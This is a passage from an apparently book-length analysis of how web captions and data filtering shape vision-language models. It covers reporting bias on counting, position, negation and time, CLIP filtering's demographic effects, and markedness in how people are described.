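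Nicolicioiu and colleagues train their own CLIP model from scratch on the whole pool instead of borrowing one. They use it to score every pair, then train it further on a mixture in which the top 30% or 40% of pairs count double. They repeat these steps as the model improves. Low-scoring pairs stay in the mixture, so the model can still learn from difficult labels that it scored too low at first. In tests on DataComp's smallest pool, this did better than selecting pairs with OpenAI's CLIP. The method doesn't depend on another company's secret data, but it still scores pairs by the cosine similarity between image and text, so parrot captions should keep their advantage.

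In *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced similarity with a written definition of quality. They had a commercial AI model write captions for a varied set of web images, each at one of four grades of quality. The lowest-grade captions were unrelated to the image, the second grade had major errors, the third had one wrong detail, and the best were accurate and "comprehensive". They then trained a small vision-language model to predict the grade. Models trained on the data it selected answered an average of 31.3% of questions correctly across five tests, compared with 28.7% for models trained on data selected by a data filtering network. On the test that requires reading, the scores were 32.5% and 30.7%, but models trained with another filter, which graded captions on the quality of their text, scored 35.2%.

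An advantage of a written definition is that people can read it and argue with it. This one requires full and accurate detail, so it comes closer than a similarity score to requiring a description. But it doesn't take the page into account, so the caption about Cavendish bananas as a commercial variety would probably get a poor grade even on a page where it was exactly what readers needed.

### Whose pictures the filter removes

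Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied DataComp's filter to its pool of 12.8 million pairs and compared how often it kept different kinds of pair. By design, it kept 30% overall. It kept 48% of pairs with English text, a much higher share than for any other language, as one would expect of a filter trained on English. Spanish, Dutch and French had the next highest rates. Pairs from sites in non-Western countries were generally kept less often too, but the gap was smaller among pairs with English text, and in some comparisons it disappeared.

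CLIP filtering kept texts with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" less often than texts with other identity words. Earlier research had found the same pattern in filters designed to block offensive language, but CLIP was not trained to do that.

For the images, Hong and colleagues ran commercial face-analysis software on a sample and kept the roughly 11,000 images in which it found exactly one face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% after. A second method, which compared the faces with a database of people who had stated their own gender, found a smaller gap that also widened. Its counts work out to 26% before filtering and 39% after. The filter kept images of girls and young women more often than those of boys and young men, but kept images of older women less often than those of older men.

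Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, because the filter removes a larger share of groups that were already scarce. The pattern doesn't hold for every group they examined. When they sorted faces by race, images in the Asian group passed the filter least often, followed by White, Latino and Black, even though the White group was by far the largest before filtering. The labels are software estimates, and the software makes more errors for some groups than others and has only two gender categories.

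The audit can't show that CLIP scored a pair lower because of who was pictured. Some groups may appear more often on sites with poor alt text, so any filter based on how well text matches images would remove more of their pictures. The sites with the highest survival rates support the idea that writing habits matter. Many were stock photo agencies, which need text that describes each photograph so that customers can find it. Another was a marketplace for teaching materials, whose images are often worksheets and so probably contain a lot of printed text.

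## Counting, position, negation and time: what writers leave out

Filtering only selects from existing labels, so it can't supply details that people rarely write down. Writers are especially likely to leave out where things are in relation to each other, exactly how many there are, what is absent, and what happens before or after the moment pictured. Kamath and colleagues argued in February 2026 that these omissions explain why vision-language models have done badly on questions about such details. They also argued that larger datasets won't solve the problem, because people leave out the same things however many labels a developer collects. They have strong evidence about what writers omit, but more mixed evidence about how the omissions affect models.

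### Why people leave these details out

The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, and he set out maxims that describe how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, he grouped them into four categories. Quantity means giving as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Quality means trying to say only what is true, Relation means being relevant, and Manner means being clear. Course notes from the University of Washington list more specific maxims, such as not saying things without evidence (Quality), and being brief and avoiding ambiguity (Manner).

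Kamath and colleagues apply the maxims to labels. If a photograph shows a cat to the left of a dog, most people will write "a cat and a dog". Adding "left of" would suggest that the position mattered, and a reader might not know whether it meant the viewer's left or the dog's. Writing "six cats" takes more effort than "a group of cats" because the writer has to count them, and few readers care about the exact number. A writer who mentioned that the picture of a cat and a dog contains no parrots would leave readers wondering why. If a boy is throwing a ball, what happens next is either too obvious to mention, such as the ball falling, or something the writer may have no evidence about.

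People do include these details when they have a reason to. A writer who knows that the cat in the picture has just been adopted may well mention it in the label, and may describe where the cat is sitting. Convention also matters. People usually locate the smaller, more movable thing by reference to the larger one, so "a poster above a bed" sounds natural and "a bed under a poster" doesn't.

How much information is too much also depends on whether the reader can see the picture. A blind reader can't see which side the cat is on, as a sighted reader of a caption can. Blind participants in Muehlbradt and Kane's study often had to ask about composition. Sighted writers who leave out what seems obvious to them will therefore omit some things that blind readers want to know.

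Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used "reporting bias" to mean the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They studied software that learns general knowledge from text, often on the assumption that frequent statements are more likely to be true. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. Phrases like "her eyes" were almost 400 times as common as phrases like "her spleen". Gordon and Van Durme explained this partly by Grice's maxim of quantity and partly by people's wish to be interesting. They noted that "The tree had no branches" is informative only because trees usually have branches. Captions that mention an absence are therefore likely to come from unusual scenes.

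Misra and colleagues measured the same bias in image captions. They used COCO, which has a separate record of the objects in each picture, and compared that record with the captions. Among 73 kinds of object, captions mentioned the most neglected kind only about half as often as it appeared, and many of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized. Objects are probably the easiest thing to mention, so writers presumably leave out numbers and positions much more often.

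### How rare the details are

To estimate how often labels contain these details, Kamath and colleagues searched several datasets for keywords. They used "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for position, the numbers from two to ten as words or digits for counting, "not" and "n't" for negation, and "before" and "after" for time. Many matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so they checked 100 matches by hand for each category in each dataset and reduced the totals accordingly.

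The table gives their estimates of the share of texts that really contain each kind of detail. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are generative models with open training data. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's text, and Molmo's includes descriptions commissioned from people. The second column shows the LAION-2B rates multiplied by that dataset's 2.32 billion pairs.

| Detail | LAION-2B | Captions in LAION-2B | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | Molmo |
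|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 2.3 million | 3.7% | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 39 million | 10.4% | 6.0% | 16.8% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Time | 0.2% | 4.6 million | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These are rough estimates. With 100 checked matches, the true rate for counting in LAION-2B could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 2.4%. The keyword lists are also short and would miss "a beach with no people", "a house without windows" and "a dog behind a tree", so the rates are probably too low for each category as a whole. For negation, a longer list might not raise the rate much. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) reports that an earlier study found any negation word in only 0.7% of LAION-400M captions, and Kamath and colleagues' own keywords matched 0.8% of LAION-2B before they removed the irrelevant cases.

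A small share of a huge dataset can still be a lot of text. LAION-2B has about twice as many captions that describe a position as COCO has captions in total. Stated counts are about half as common in LAION's captions as the word "black", which occurs in 3.2% of them. So a model trained on LAION-2B may see enough examples of both to learn from.

Kamath and colleagues reply that models need more examples to learn some details than others. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can apply what it learned from one to the other. But a scene "before a game" looks nothing like one "before an exam". This also explains why a model can learn that bananas are yellow even though "yellow banana" is a rarer phrase than "green banana", because it can learn yellow from other things. The argument is convincing for time but less so for "left of", which describes much the same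 arrangement whatever the objects are.

### Asking people for the missing details

If people leave these details out because nobody asks for them, they should include them when asked. Kamath and colleagues tested this by paying people to caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote the fourth to ask for all four kinds of detail. Each caption had to be at least eight words long. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained each kind of detail, as checked by hand.

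| Instructions | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
| PixMo (part of Molmo's data) | 21% | 43% | 12% | 1% |
| New instructions | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions called for counts and positions, and writers supplied more of both. Negation and time became common only under the new instructions, which called for all four. Everyone captioned the same photographs, so differences between the pictures can't explain the result. The result also shows that people can describe these details but normally choose not to. However, the new instructions produced fewer positions than PixMo's, perhaps because writers with four things to cover spend less effort on each.

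Asking only for longer captions was less effective. The researchers collected 50 more captions under COCO's instructions, this time with a minimum of 50 words. Ten described a position and 25 gave a count, roughly double the earlier rates. None mentioned an absence or another moment in time, so a developer who wants those details has to ask for them explicitly.

It is less clear that half of the captions in a training set need to mention something absent. A person who has to name a missing thing can choose almost anything, and "there are no parrots" is true but useless for most pictures. The study counted captions that contained a negation, but did not assess whether anyone would want to know about the missing thing.

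Labels written by models have similar gaps. LLaVA-1.5's data collection asked for counts and relative positions, but its text rarely mentions absences or time. Numbers appeared in 12.4% of its texts, but the hand check reduced the estimate for real counts to 6.0%. Many of the rejected matches for counting and position were errors in the text, such as "left of" for something on the right. Kamath and colleagues describe a circular problem in which models that are bad at counting and position write poor labels about them, which are then used to train other models.

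### What the models scored

Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing tests to check whether models had learned to handle these details. Each test requires the model to pick the right text for a picture.

- *Position:* 412 photographs, each showing two household objects. The model chooses between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of", so guessing gives 25%.
- *Counting:* 507 pictures of two to ten objects. The model chooses the number, and guessing gives 11.1%.
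- *Negation:* 800 pictures of single objects. The model chooses between four statements of the form "a photo of a ball that is not striped", only one of which is true, so guessing gives 25%.
- *Time:* 200 pictures taken before or after some event. The model chooses between the two, and guessing gives 50%.

People got every question right. The next table shows the models' scores. The CLIP column covers five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION. The other columns give scores for two versions of each model, with the weaker version overall first.

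| Test | Guessing | CLIP, five sizes | LLaVA-1.5 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 25% | 26.0–30.6% | 37.6%, 61.7% | 75.5%, 87.6% |
| Counting | 11.1% | 43.4–64.1% | 47.3%, 48.9% | 77.5%, 83.8% |
| Negation | 25% | 11.5–13.2% | 33.4%, 28.4% | 38.4%, 41.3% |
| Time | 50% | 52.0–59.0% | 72.5%, 74.5% | 78.0%, 80.5% |

CLIP scored close to chance on position and time. It did much better on counting, but that test's pictures originally came from LAION, so the models had probably trained on many of them.

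CLIP scored far below chance on negation, as a model that ignores the word "not" would. Suppose a picture shows a red, round, shiny ball, and the four captions call it "not red", "not round", "not shiny" and "not striped". Such a model will prefer one of the first three captions, because red, round and shiny all match the picture. It will choose the correct caption, "not striped", only if it fails to recognise the other attributes. Kamath and colleagues confirmed that CLIP behaved this way, getting the negated question right on the items where it got the plain one wrong.

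They then tested whether scale helps, using 32 OpenCLIP models that varied in size, amount of training data (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pairs) and number of examples processed during training. Errors on ImageNet fell steeply as training compute increased, but errors on position and time did not fall. Errors on negation fell very slightly, and the fitted error rate stayed at about 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that, by the fitted curve, matching people would take several orders of magnitude more compute.

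The paper treats this as proof that scale can't overcome reporting bias. That claim is too strong, because the paper also lists as a limitation that such trends may not continue at much larger scales. In addition, the experiment changes only the scale of contrastive training on LAION. Scaling up gives little or no improvement on three of the four tests, but the experiment can't separate the effect of LAION's text from that of the training method.

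Kamath and colleagues also tested a CLIP model trained partly on foreign captions translated into English, since people who speak different languages tend to mention different things. Compared with the LAION model of the same size, it scored lower on position (27.4% against 30.6%), counting (23.3% against 43.4%) and time (51.5% against 58.5%), but higher on negation (15.5% against 11.5%). They conclude that speakers of all languages leave out these details. That may well be true, but the scores are weak evidence for it. They did not report how often the translated captions contain such details, and the large drop in counting could have occurred because the test favours models trained on LAION's pictures.

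### Is the missing text to blame?

Models trained on text that more often includes counts, positions, negation and time generally score higher, though several comparisons don't follow this pattern. LAION has low rates of all four, and models trained on it do worst overall.

Molmo's text describes position less than half as often as LLaVA-1.5's does, yet both versions of Molmo score much higher on position. Molmo's text also mentions time half as often, and Molmo again scores higher. The position result is probably due to Molmo also training on data that gives the coordinates of objects in the picture, which the text search did not count. If so, reporting bias may still matter, but a developer could overcome it without captions that say "left of".

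Scale did help in one case. The larger version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.7% on position and the smaller one 37.6%, although both trained on the same image-text data. The larger version's bigger language model may have made better use of the image encoder's output. On the other three tests, the larger version did about the same as the smaller one or worse.

Absolute numbers are also a problem for the theory. LLaVA-1.5 trained on about a million examples, so the 4.7% that describe a position number only in the tens of thousands. The CLIP models trained on LAION-2B had more than two million such examples and scored close to chance. The share of captions may matter more than the number, because a model has limited capacity and training time. But LLaVA-1.5 also has a language model that had already learned how people use "left" and "under", and it could compare all the options at once, while CLIP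 scores each caption separately.

An experiment that changes only the text would be better evidence, and Kamath and colleagues ran a small one. They fine-tuned the larger LLaVA-1.5 model on about 26,000 examples, of which 39% involved counting, the same share that their instructions had produced in captions. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. A control model fine-tuned on the same number of examples, with only 6.9% about counting, reached 50.7%. (The paper's main results give the original model 48.9%, not 49.8%.)

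The difference from the control is 3.7 percentage points, or about 19 of the 507 pictures, which could be partly luck. The extra examples also came from a set of questions about how many things a picture shows, not from captions written under the new instructions. The experiment therefore suggests that practice at counting improves counting a little, but it doesn't test whether fuller captions would do the same. Kamath and colleagues say they lacked the resources to build a large training set from their instructions.

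### An objective that is too easy

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, had earlier blamed the training objective. They suspected that CLIP can do well in training by treating a caption as a "bag of words", ignoring word order, because a batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order. If only one caption in the batch mentions a horse and grass, a model can match it to its picture without representing that the horse is eating the grass.

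One paper tested CLIP on pairs of captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating ...". CLIP chose correctly 59% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The paper also tested CLIP on finding the right caption for each COCO picture after all the words in each caption had been shuffled. CLIP still ranked a correct caption first for 34.1% of the pictures, compared with 50.3% for the intact captions. The paper calls the losses from shuffling "marginal", which is hard to accept for a drop of about a third. Even so, CLIP kept most of its performance without word order, and contrastive training rewards matching pictures to captions in this way.

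To fix this, they fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with harder examples, adding captions with swapped words as wrong answers and image-caption pairs whose pictures closely resembled others in the batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, is named after these negative examples, not after negation. It scored 81% on the test of relations, while a control model fine-tuned on COCO without the hard examples scored 63%. The gap was wider on a test of choosing a COCO caption over four scrambled versions, where guessing gives 20%. NegCLIP scored 86%, the original CLIP 46% and the control only 36%, so ordinary fine-tuning on well-written captions had made the model less sensitive to word order.

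This is good evidence that rich captions are not enough if the training objective doesn't require the model to use them. But the scrambled-caption test resembles NegCLIP's training task. A model can sometimes reject a scrambled caption without using the image, as Lin, Chen and colleagues showed for other benchmarks. The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because a swapped caption is new text.

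Negation is a better test of the two explanations. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples. One task is to retrieve pictures for requests such as "a beach with no people". The other is to choose between four statements about what a picture does or doesn't include. On photographs from the standard VOC2007 set, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct statement described what was present, but only 3% when it described what was missing. Larger and newer models of the same general type did no better. On chest X-rays, two medical models scored 15.8 and 33.2 points lower when they had to tell a condition from its absence than when they had to tell it from another condition.

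NegCLIP scored 28.6% on the four-way questions about COCO pictures, below ordinary CLIP's 39.2%. Its training included captions with swapped words but was not designed to teach negation, so hard examples seem to teach only the distinctions they contain.

Alhamoud and colleagues then used a language model to add statements about missing objects to the captions of Conceptual 12M, after checking with an object detector that the objects were absent. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on the original captions, the new captions, and the new captions plus multiple-choice questions, which had their own loss.

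| Further training of CLIP | Retrieval with negated requests | Four-way choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Captions with negation | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Captions with negation, plus multiple choice | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Retrieval here means that the right picture was among the model's top five. Most of the gain in retrieval also appeared with the original captions, so it had little to do with negation. But in the four-way choice, the score was 12.6 points higher with negation captions than with the original ones under the same contrastive loss, so better text can help without a new objective. The multiple-choice loss added another 7.1 points, but it came with extra captions and practice at the test's format, and it made retrieval worse.

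Other researchers disagree about how much text could achieve. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the failure comes from how a model compares images with texts as well as from a lack of data. *Know-Thy-Not* cites a theoretical argument that no shared embedding space of CLIP's kind can represent both basic content and negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives more grounds for optimism. It reports that CLIP's text encoder already records negation but makes little use of it, and that shifting the encoder's internal values in one direction makes the model respond to "not" without retraining. If so, the encoder learned something about negation from ordinary web labels, but contrastive training did little to make the model use it. Koishigarina and colleagues found much the same with colours, which CLIP's image embeddings recorded but its matching did not use.

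Kamath and colleagues accept part of this argument in an appendix. They note that a count or position is usually additional to a caption's main content, which is often enough by itself to find the right picture, so a model can do well on the contrastive loss without using the additional details. By their figures, only about one in eight of the LAION captions that matched the negation keywords described a visible absence. "Not" is therefore usually no guide to what is missing from the picture, which may be another reason for CLIP to ignore it.

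The two explanations are therefore compatible, as the example with bananas and bits also suggests. The results on negation suggest that developers can make progress by changing either the text or the task, and they don't support the idea that rarity alone makes these skills unlearnable.

### How newer models do

Kamath and colleagues tested commercial models from 2024, and some already did well. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on position, 88.2% on counting and 97.0% on time. Negation was much harder, with o1 scoring 64.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0% and GPT-4o only 22.2%, which is below chance. Nobody outside the companies knows what data these models were trained on, so we can't tell from their scores whether better labels or later training explains the good results.

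Newer tests are harder. On *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 scored 76% for "left of" and 83% for "right of". It did better on relations such as "in front of", though some of these had fewer than ten examples. The paper suggests that models can guess such relations more easily from which objects usually go together. Kamath and colleagues also found left and right harder for models than "on" and "under".

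*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested counting in nine models, though not the largest available in late 2026. The dot column in this table gives the largest number of dots up to which a model was exactly right at least 80% of the time. The other columns give the percentage of photographs for which it gave the exact number.

| Model | Dots | Photographs of 2–10 objects | Photographs of 8–80 objects |
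|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 88.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74.4% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 66.7% | 12.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 58.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62.2% | 11.0% |

Writers of web labels switch to "several" or "a group of" as numbers rise, so one would expect models trained on those labels to count small groups well and large ones badly. But limits on how models process pictures could produce the same pattern. Jia, Geng and colleagues cite work finding that a model's visual features can contain the right number even when its answer is wrong. They also let the models place numbered marks on the objects while counting, but this rarely improved accuracy.

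Some facts about a picture are even less likely to appear in a label. If a photo shows a cat and its reflection, few people would bother to write that the two are the same animal. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models on scenes with mirrors and glass, using sets of about seven questions, such as how many cats are visible and how many there really are. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question correctly in 13.4% of the sets, compared with 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 96% for people. Missing labels may contribute to this gap, but the study doesn't test that, and matching each reflection to its cat takes reasoning as well as recognition.

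Recent evidence on negation is thinner. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, negated existing questions about pictures and found that 20 generative models did much worse on the negated versions. As model size increased, scores first fell and then rose, so a trend fitted only to small models could be misleading. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (October 2026) still describes negation as a weakness of models that answer questions about images.

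Tests of time now go beyond choosing between "before" and "after". *Chronological Blindness* (2026), for example, tests whether a model can put four shuffled pictures of one process in order, or judge whether minutes, days or years separate two of them. Even a label like "before the game" would help a model little with these tasks, since it describes a single moment and doesn't indicate how long anything takes.

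## How people and places are described

What writers leave out when they describe people in a picture depends partly on whom they consider normal. They may call a woman "a nurse" and a man "a male nurse", although the gender of both is equally visible. Linguists call the longer form marked, because the extra word signals an unusual case, and the plain form unmarked. Both descriptions are accurate, but a model trained on enough of them will learn that "nurse" alone usually means a woman.

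### Who gets an adjective

Much of the evidence on markedness comes from Flickr30K, a dataset of over 30,000 photographs with five descriptions each. Paid crowd workers wrote the descriptions following instructions, so they are not alt text. Among other things, the workers were told not to make unfounded assumptions about what was happening.

To check whether the workers described only what was visible, van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, sorted all 697 photographs whose descriptions contained the word "baby". The table shows the number of photographs for which at least one of the five writers mentioned ethnicity or skin colour, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

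| Baby | Photographs | Photographs with a marker | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Asian | 66 | 3 | 4.5% |
| Black | 36 | 4 | 11.1% |

These numbers are small, and the search probably missed some markers because it covered only a few phrases, such as "Asian baby". Most Asian and Black babies had no marker either. But the difference between the groups is large, and writers also agreed more on marking Asian and Black babies. When at least one writer used a marker, an average of three writers in five did so for an Asian baby, two in five for a Black baby and one in five for a white baby.

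The pattern also appears in Dutch and German. In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017) compared English, Dutch and German descriptions of 1,014 Flickr30K photographs. Dutch and German writers mentioned that someone was white only to contrast that person with someone else in the picture, and English writers did the same with just five exceptions. White people are the majority in all three countries, which would make being white the default that writers leave unstated.

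If so, the default should change with the writer, and two earlier studies cited by van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that it does. In one, English-speaking writers described a woman taking a photograph as "Asian", while Chinese writers described her as "middle-aged". In the other, Japanese writers described COCO's photographs, most of which come from Europe and the United States. They used "foreign" and "overseas" so often that the researchers changed the instructions to stop them.

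Describing someone with an adjective does not prove that the writer is prejudiced. Some people in the photographs wore kilts or other traditional dress meant to show membership of a group. Workers who had to write something about a dull picture may have mentioned skin colour because they could think of nothing else to say. A writer who calls a match "a girls basketball game" may only be trying to be precise.

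Writers also added things they could not have seen. One Flickr30K photograph shows a blond woman and a bald man with his arms crossed. Four of its five descriptions set the scene at work, and one reads "A worker is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture". *Talking about other people* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2018) sorts the dataset's labels for people into 20 categories, including religion, weight, occupation and social group ("homeless", "middle class"). The researchers warn that a label can be consistent without being true. When writers agree on a guess, a generative model learns it more easily, because repeating it lowers the model's loss.

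### The people in LAION-400M

Researchers who study such habits in web labels need to know who is in the pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) set out to label every visible person in the dataset. Detection software drew about 277 million boxes around people in the 376 million images the team could download. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left about 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

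There were too many people to label by hand, so the team had three vision-language models label samples for perceived gender and race. It then trained a classifier for each, almost entirely on examples where all three models agreed, and ran both on every box. The gender classifier labelled 42% of the boxes as men, 35% as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed. The race classifier labelled about 28% as White, roughly four times as many as Black, the next largest racial category. It found no clear sign of race in more than half of the boxes.

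Two people then checked 648 images. The classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when the human checkers thought it unclear. Race was much harder to classify. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the people, and was only 0.654 between the two people. The classifier was nearly as consistent as a second human rater, but the limited agreement between the people suggests that the racial categories themselves are hard to apply consistently. Girrbach and colleagues stress that their labels record how people look to others, not how they identify.

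The team suggests that the surplus of men explains why CLIP models treat men as the default gender. A ratio of 42 to 35 seems rather small to explain that alone, and writers' habit of not stating a man's gender may matter as much.

### Words that attach to everyone in the picture

Girrbach and colleagues next searched the alt text for 63 words related to crime and compared the people in the matching images with those in the whole dataset. In the matching images, the share of men was 57% higher, the share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher, or about three times as large. The shares of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower.

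Software that scores the emotional tone of words gave similar results. Excluding neutral texts, it rated 33% of the alt texts for images of men as negative, compared with 21% for images of women and 40% for images of Middle Eastern people.

The figures for race depend on a classifier whose categories people often dispute. Its training pictures came from a search for labels that mentioned particular countries and groups, so it may have learned to rely partly on the setting. If it was more likely to classify someone as Middle Eastern in a news photograph of a conflict, the 206% figure would be too high.

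A caption that mentions a crime doesn't show which person in the picture committed it. Suppose a news site captions a photograph of two officers, a suspect and a shopkeeper "Police arrest man after robbery". The dataset pairs the caption with the image but does not mark which words refer to which person. Contrastive training matches the text to the picture as a whole, so it links "robbery" to the officers and the shopkeeper as much as to the suspect.

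With enough varied pictures, a model could learn to separate people from the events described in their labels. Police officers also appear in pictures labeled as parades, and shopkeepers in pictures labeled as shops. But only 17% of the images with people in them show both men and women, so a word about an event often appears with only one gender. If a group is rare in the dataset and appears mainly in bad news, there are fewer ordinary pictures of it to weaken its association with those events.

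The pictures themselves may be skewed this way. Girrbach and colleagues had a model describe each detected person and looked for topics that were unusually common in the descriptions of each group. Weapons and the military stood out for Middle Eastern men, while ageing, pregnancy and flowers stood out for white men or women. The model wrote these descriptions from the images, so the result reflects what people photograph and publish more than how they label it. The pattern still resembles markedness, with white people representing everyday life.

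### How well the data predict a model's bias

The audit also tested whether models pick up the associations in their training data, using 2,261 words for roles and social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, the team found the labels containing it, kept the images that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. It then measured whether CLIP models trained on LAION-400M placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men.

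A straight line fitted to the results accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on which pictures of people the team used. The team ran a similar test on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on parts of LAION-5B. They generated up to 100 usable images per word and counted the women. In this test, a straight line accounted for about 64% of the variation.

The paper summarises this by saying that co-occurrence in the data predicts 60–70% of gender bias. This figure measures how well the data predict which words lean towards men or women, and by how much relative to other words. It does not divide the bias into a share caused by the data and a share caused by the model. If a model doubled every imbalance in its data, the figure would be 100%, because the points would still fall on a perfectly straight line.

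The test doesn't prove cause either. Proving it would require training models on rebalanced data. The fit was weaker for another list with more general words. For race, the results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough beside people who weren't white.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) also connects a model's bias to its training data, and suggests that the subject of the pictures matters. In the Flickr collection that OpenAI examined for CLIP, a classifier linked about 11 million images to people and 44 million to the outdoors, so a model trained on it may have fewer chances to learn biases about people.

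### Captions that say "female mechanic" and prompts that don't

Does a model exaggerate the imbalances in its data? Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this on Stable Diffusion with 62 occupations. They generated 500 images for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with 500 training images per occupation whose captions named it. (They call all of LAION's labels captions.) For each occupation and prompt they calculated

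$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images. In their example, women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% of those in the generated ones. The generated images are 40 points from an even balance and the training images 25, so the apparent amplification is 15 points.

Across all occupations, the average was 12.57 points. But it fell steadily as the researchers chose captions that were more like the prompts.

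| Training captions used for comparison | Apparent amplification |
|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Those worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Those worded most like the prompts, without gender words | 4.35 points |

Much of this drop comes from markedness, this time in real web labels. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but 30% of the male ones. The more women there were in an occupation's pictures, the less often captions specified that a worker was a woman. When the researchers removed captions with gender words, they therefore removed many of the pictures of women in male-dominated jobs.

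The percentages for mechanics show how strong the effect can be. Suppose half the mechanics in a dataset are women, and captions for men and women are otherwise alike. The caption "mechanic", with no gender word, goes with 70% of the men and 32% of the women, so only 31% (32/102) of the pictures with that caption show women. A model that fits the data perfectly will draw a woman 31% of the time when a user asks for "a mechanic". If women were a quarter of the mechanics, it would draw a woman only 13% of the time.

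Contrastive training also favours men for the plain word "mechanic". The ideal score compares how often people write a text beside a given image with how often they write it overall. People are 2.2 times as likely to write "mechanic" beside a man as beside a woman, so the man's picture scores about 1.1 bits higher. Adding more pictures of female mechanics would not remove this gap if people kept labelling them "female mechanic", because the gap does not depend on how many women are in the dataset.

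Seshadri and colleagues also used the training captions as prompts, and the apparent amplification fell to 0.68 points. This test slightly understates amplification because many captions state the gender, and the model's images nearly always matched it. For captions without gender words, the amplification was 2.05 points. Some of the remaining gap may come from the CLIP model that Stable Diffusion uses to process prompts, whose training data are not public. The researchers also used CLIP to classify the gender of people in the images, so classification errors could affect the measurements.

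Small changes in wording also had a large effect. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

The study found that Stable Diffusion mostly does not exaggerate the gender imbalance in its training data, but a user who types "a mechanic" still gets almost only men. The user probably means any mechanic, while caption writers mostly used the word without a qualifier for the kind of mechanic they expected, and the model learned their usage. This is a clear case of a misspecified target, because fitting the captions better would not bring the model closer to what the user means. The researchers suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use.

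Test developers still treat such defaults as an open problem. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) has 1,831 sets of prompts for image generators that contrast stereotypes with their opposites. The sets cover profession, race, gender, religion, disability and several other categories.

### Whether to state race, gender and disability

Accessibility research gives developers reasons to be wary of trying to remove markedness either by deleting every word about identity from the labels or by adding such words for everyone.

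*It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 25 screen-reader users who were people of colour, non-binary or transgender. Participants wanted to hear more about people's appearance than descriptions usually included, but not in every description. The words they found acceptable depended on what the writer knew about the person's identity. Many participants came from activist networks, so they had probably thought about these questions more than most screen-reader users.

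Descriptions can affect how blind people imagine themselves as well as others. One participant, Hoang, had formed an idea of their own looks partly from how people talk about Asian people in general. Another, Marvelette, told other blind people that she was Latina with caramel, brown skin, because she had met white blind people who did not know that brown skin comes in many shades.

Organisations that write alt text have reached different compromises. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) compares the policies of Facebook, whose software generates alt text, with those of two American museums whose staff write it by hand. The museums publish their guidelines, but Facebook does not, so the researchers pieced its policies together from a research paper by the company, its website and blog posts, and news coverage.

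| | Facebook | Cooper Hewitt, New York | Museum of Contemporary Art, Chicago |
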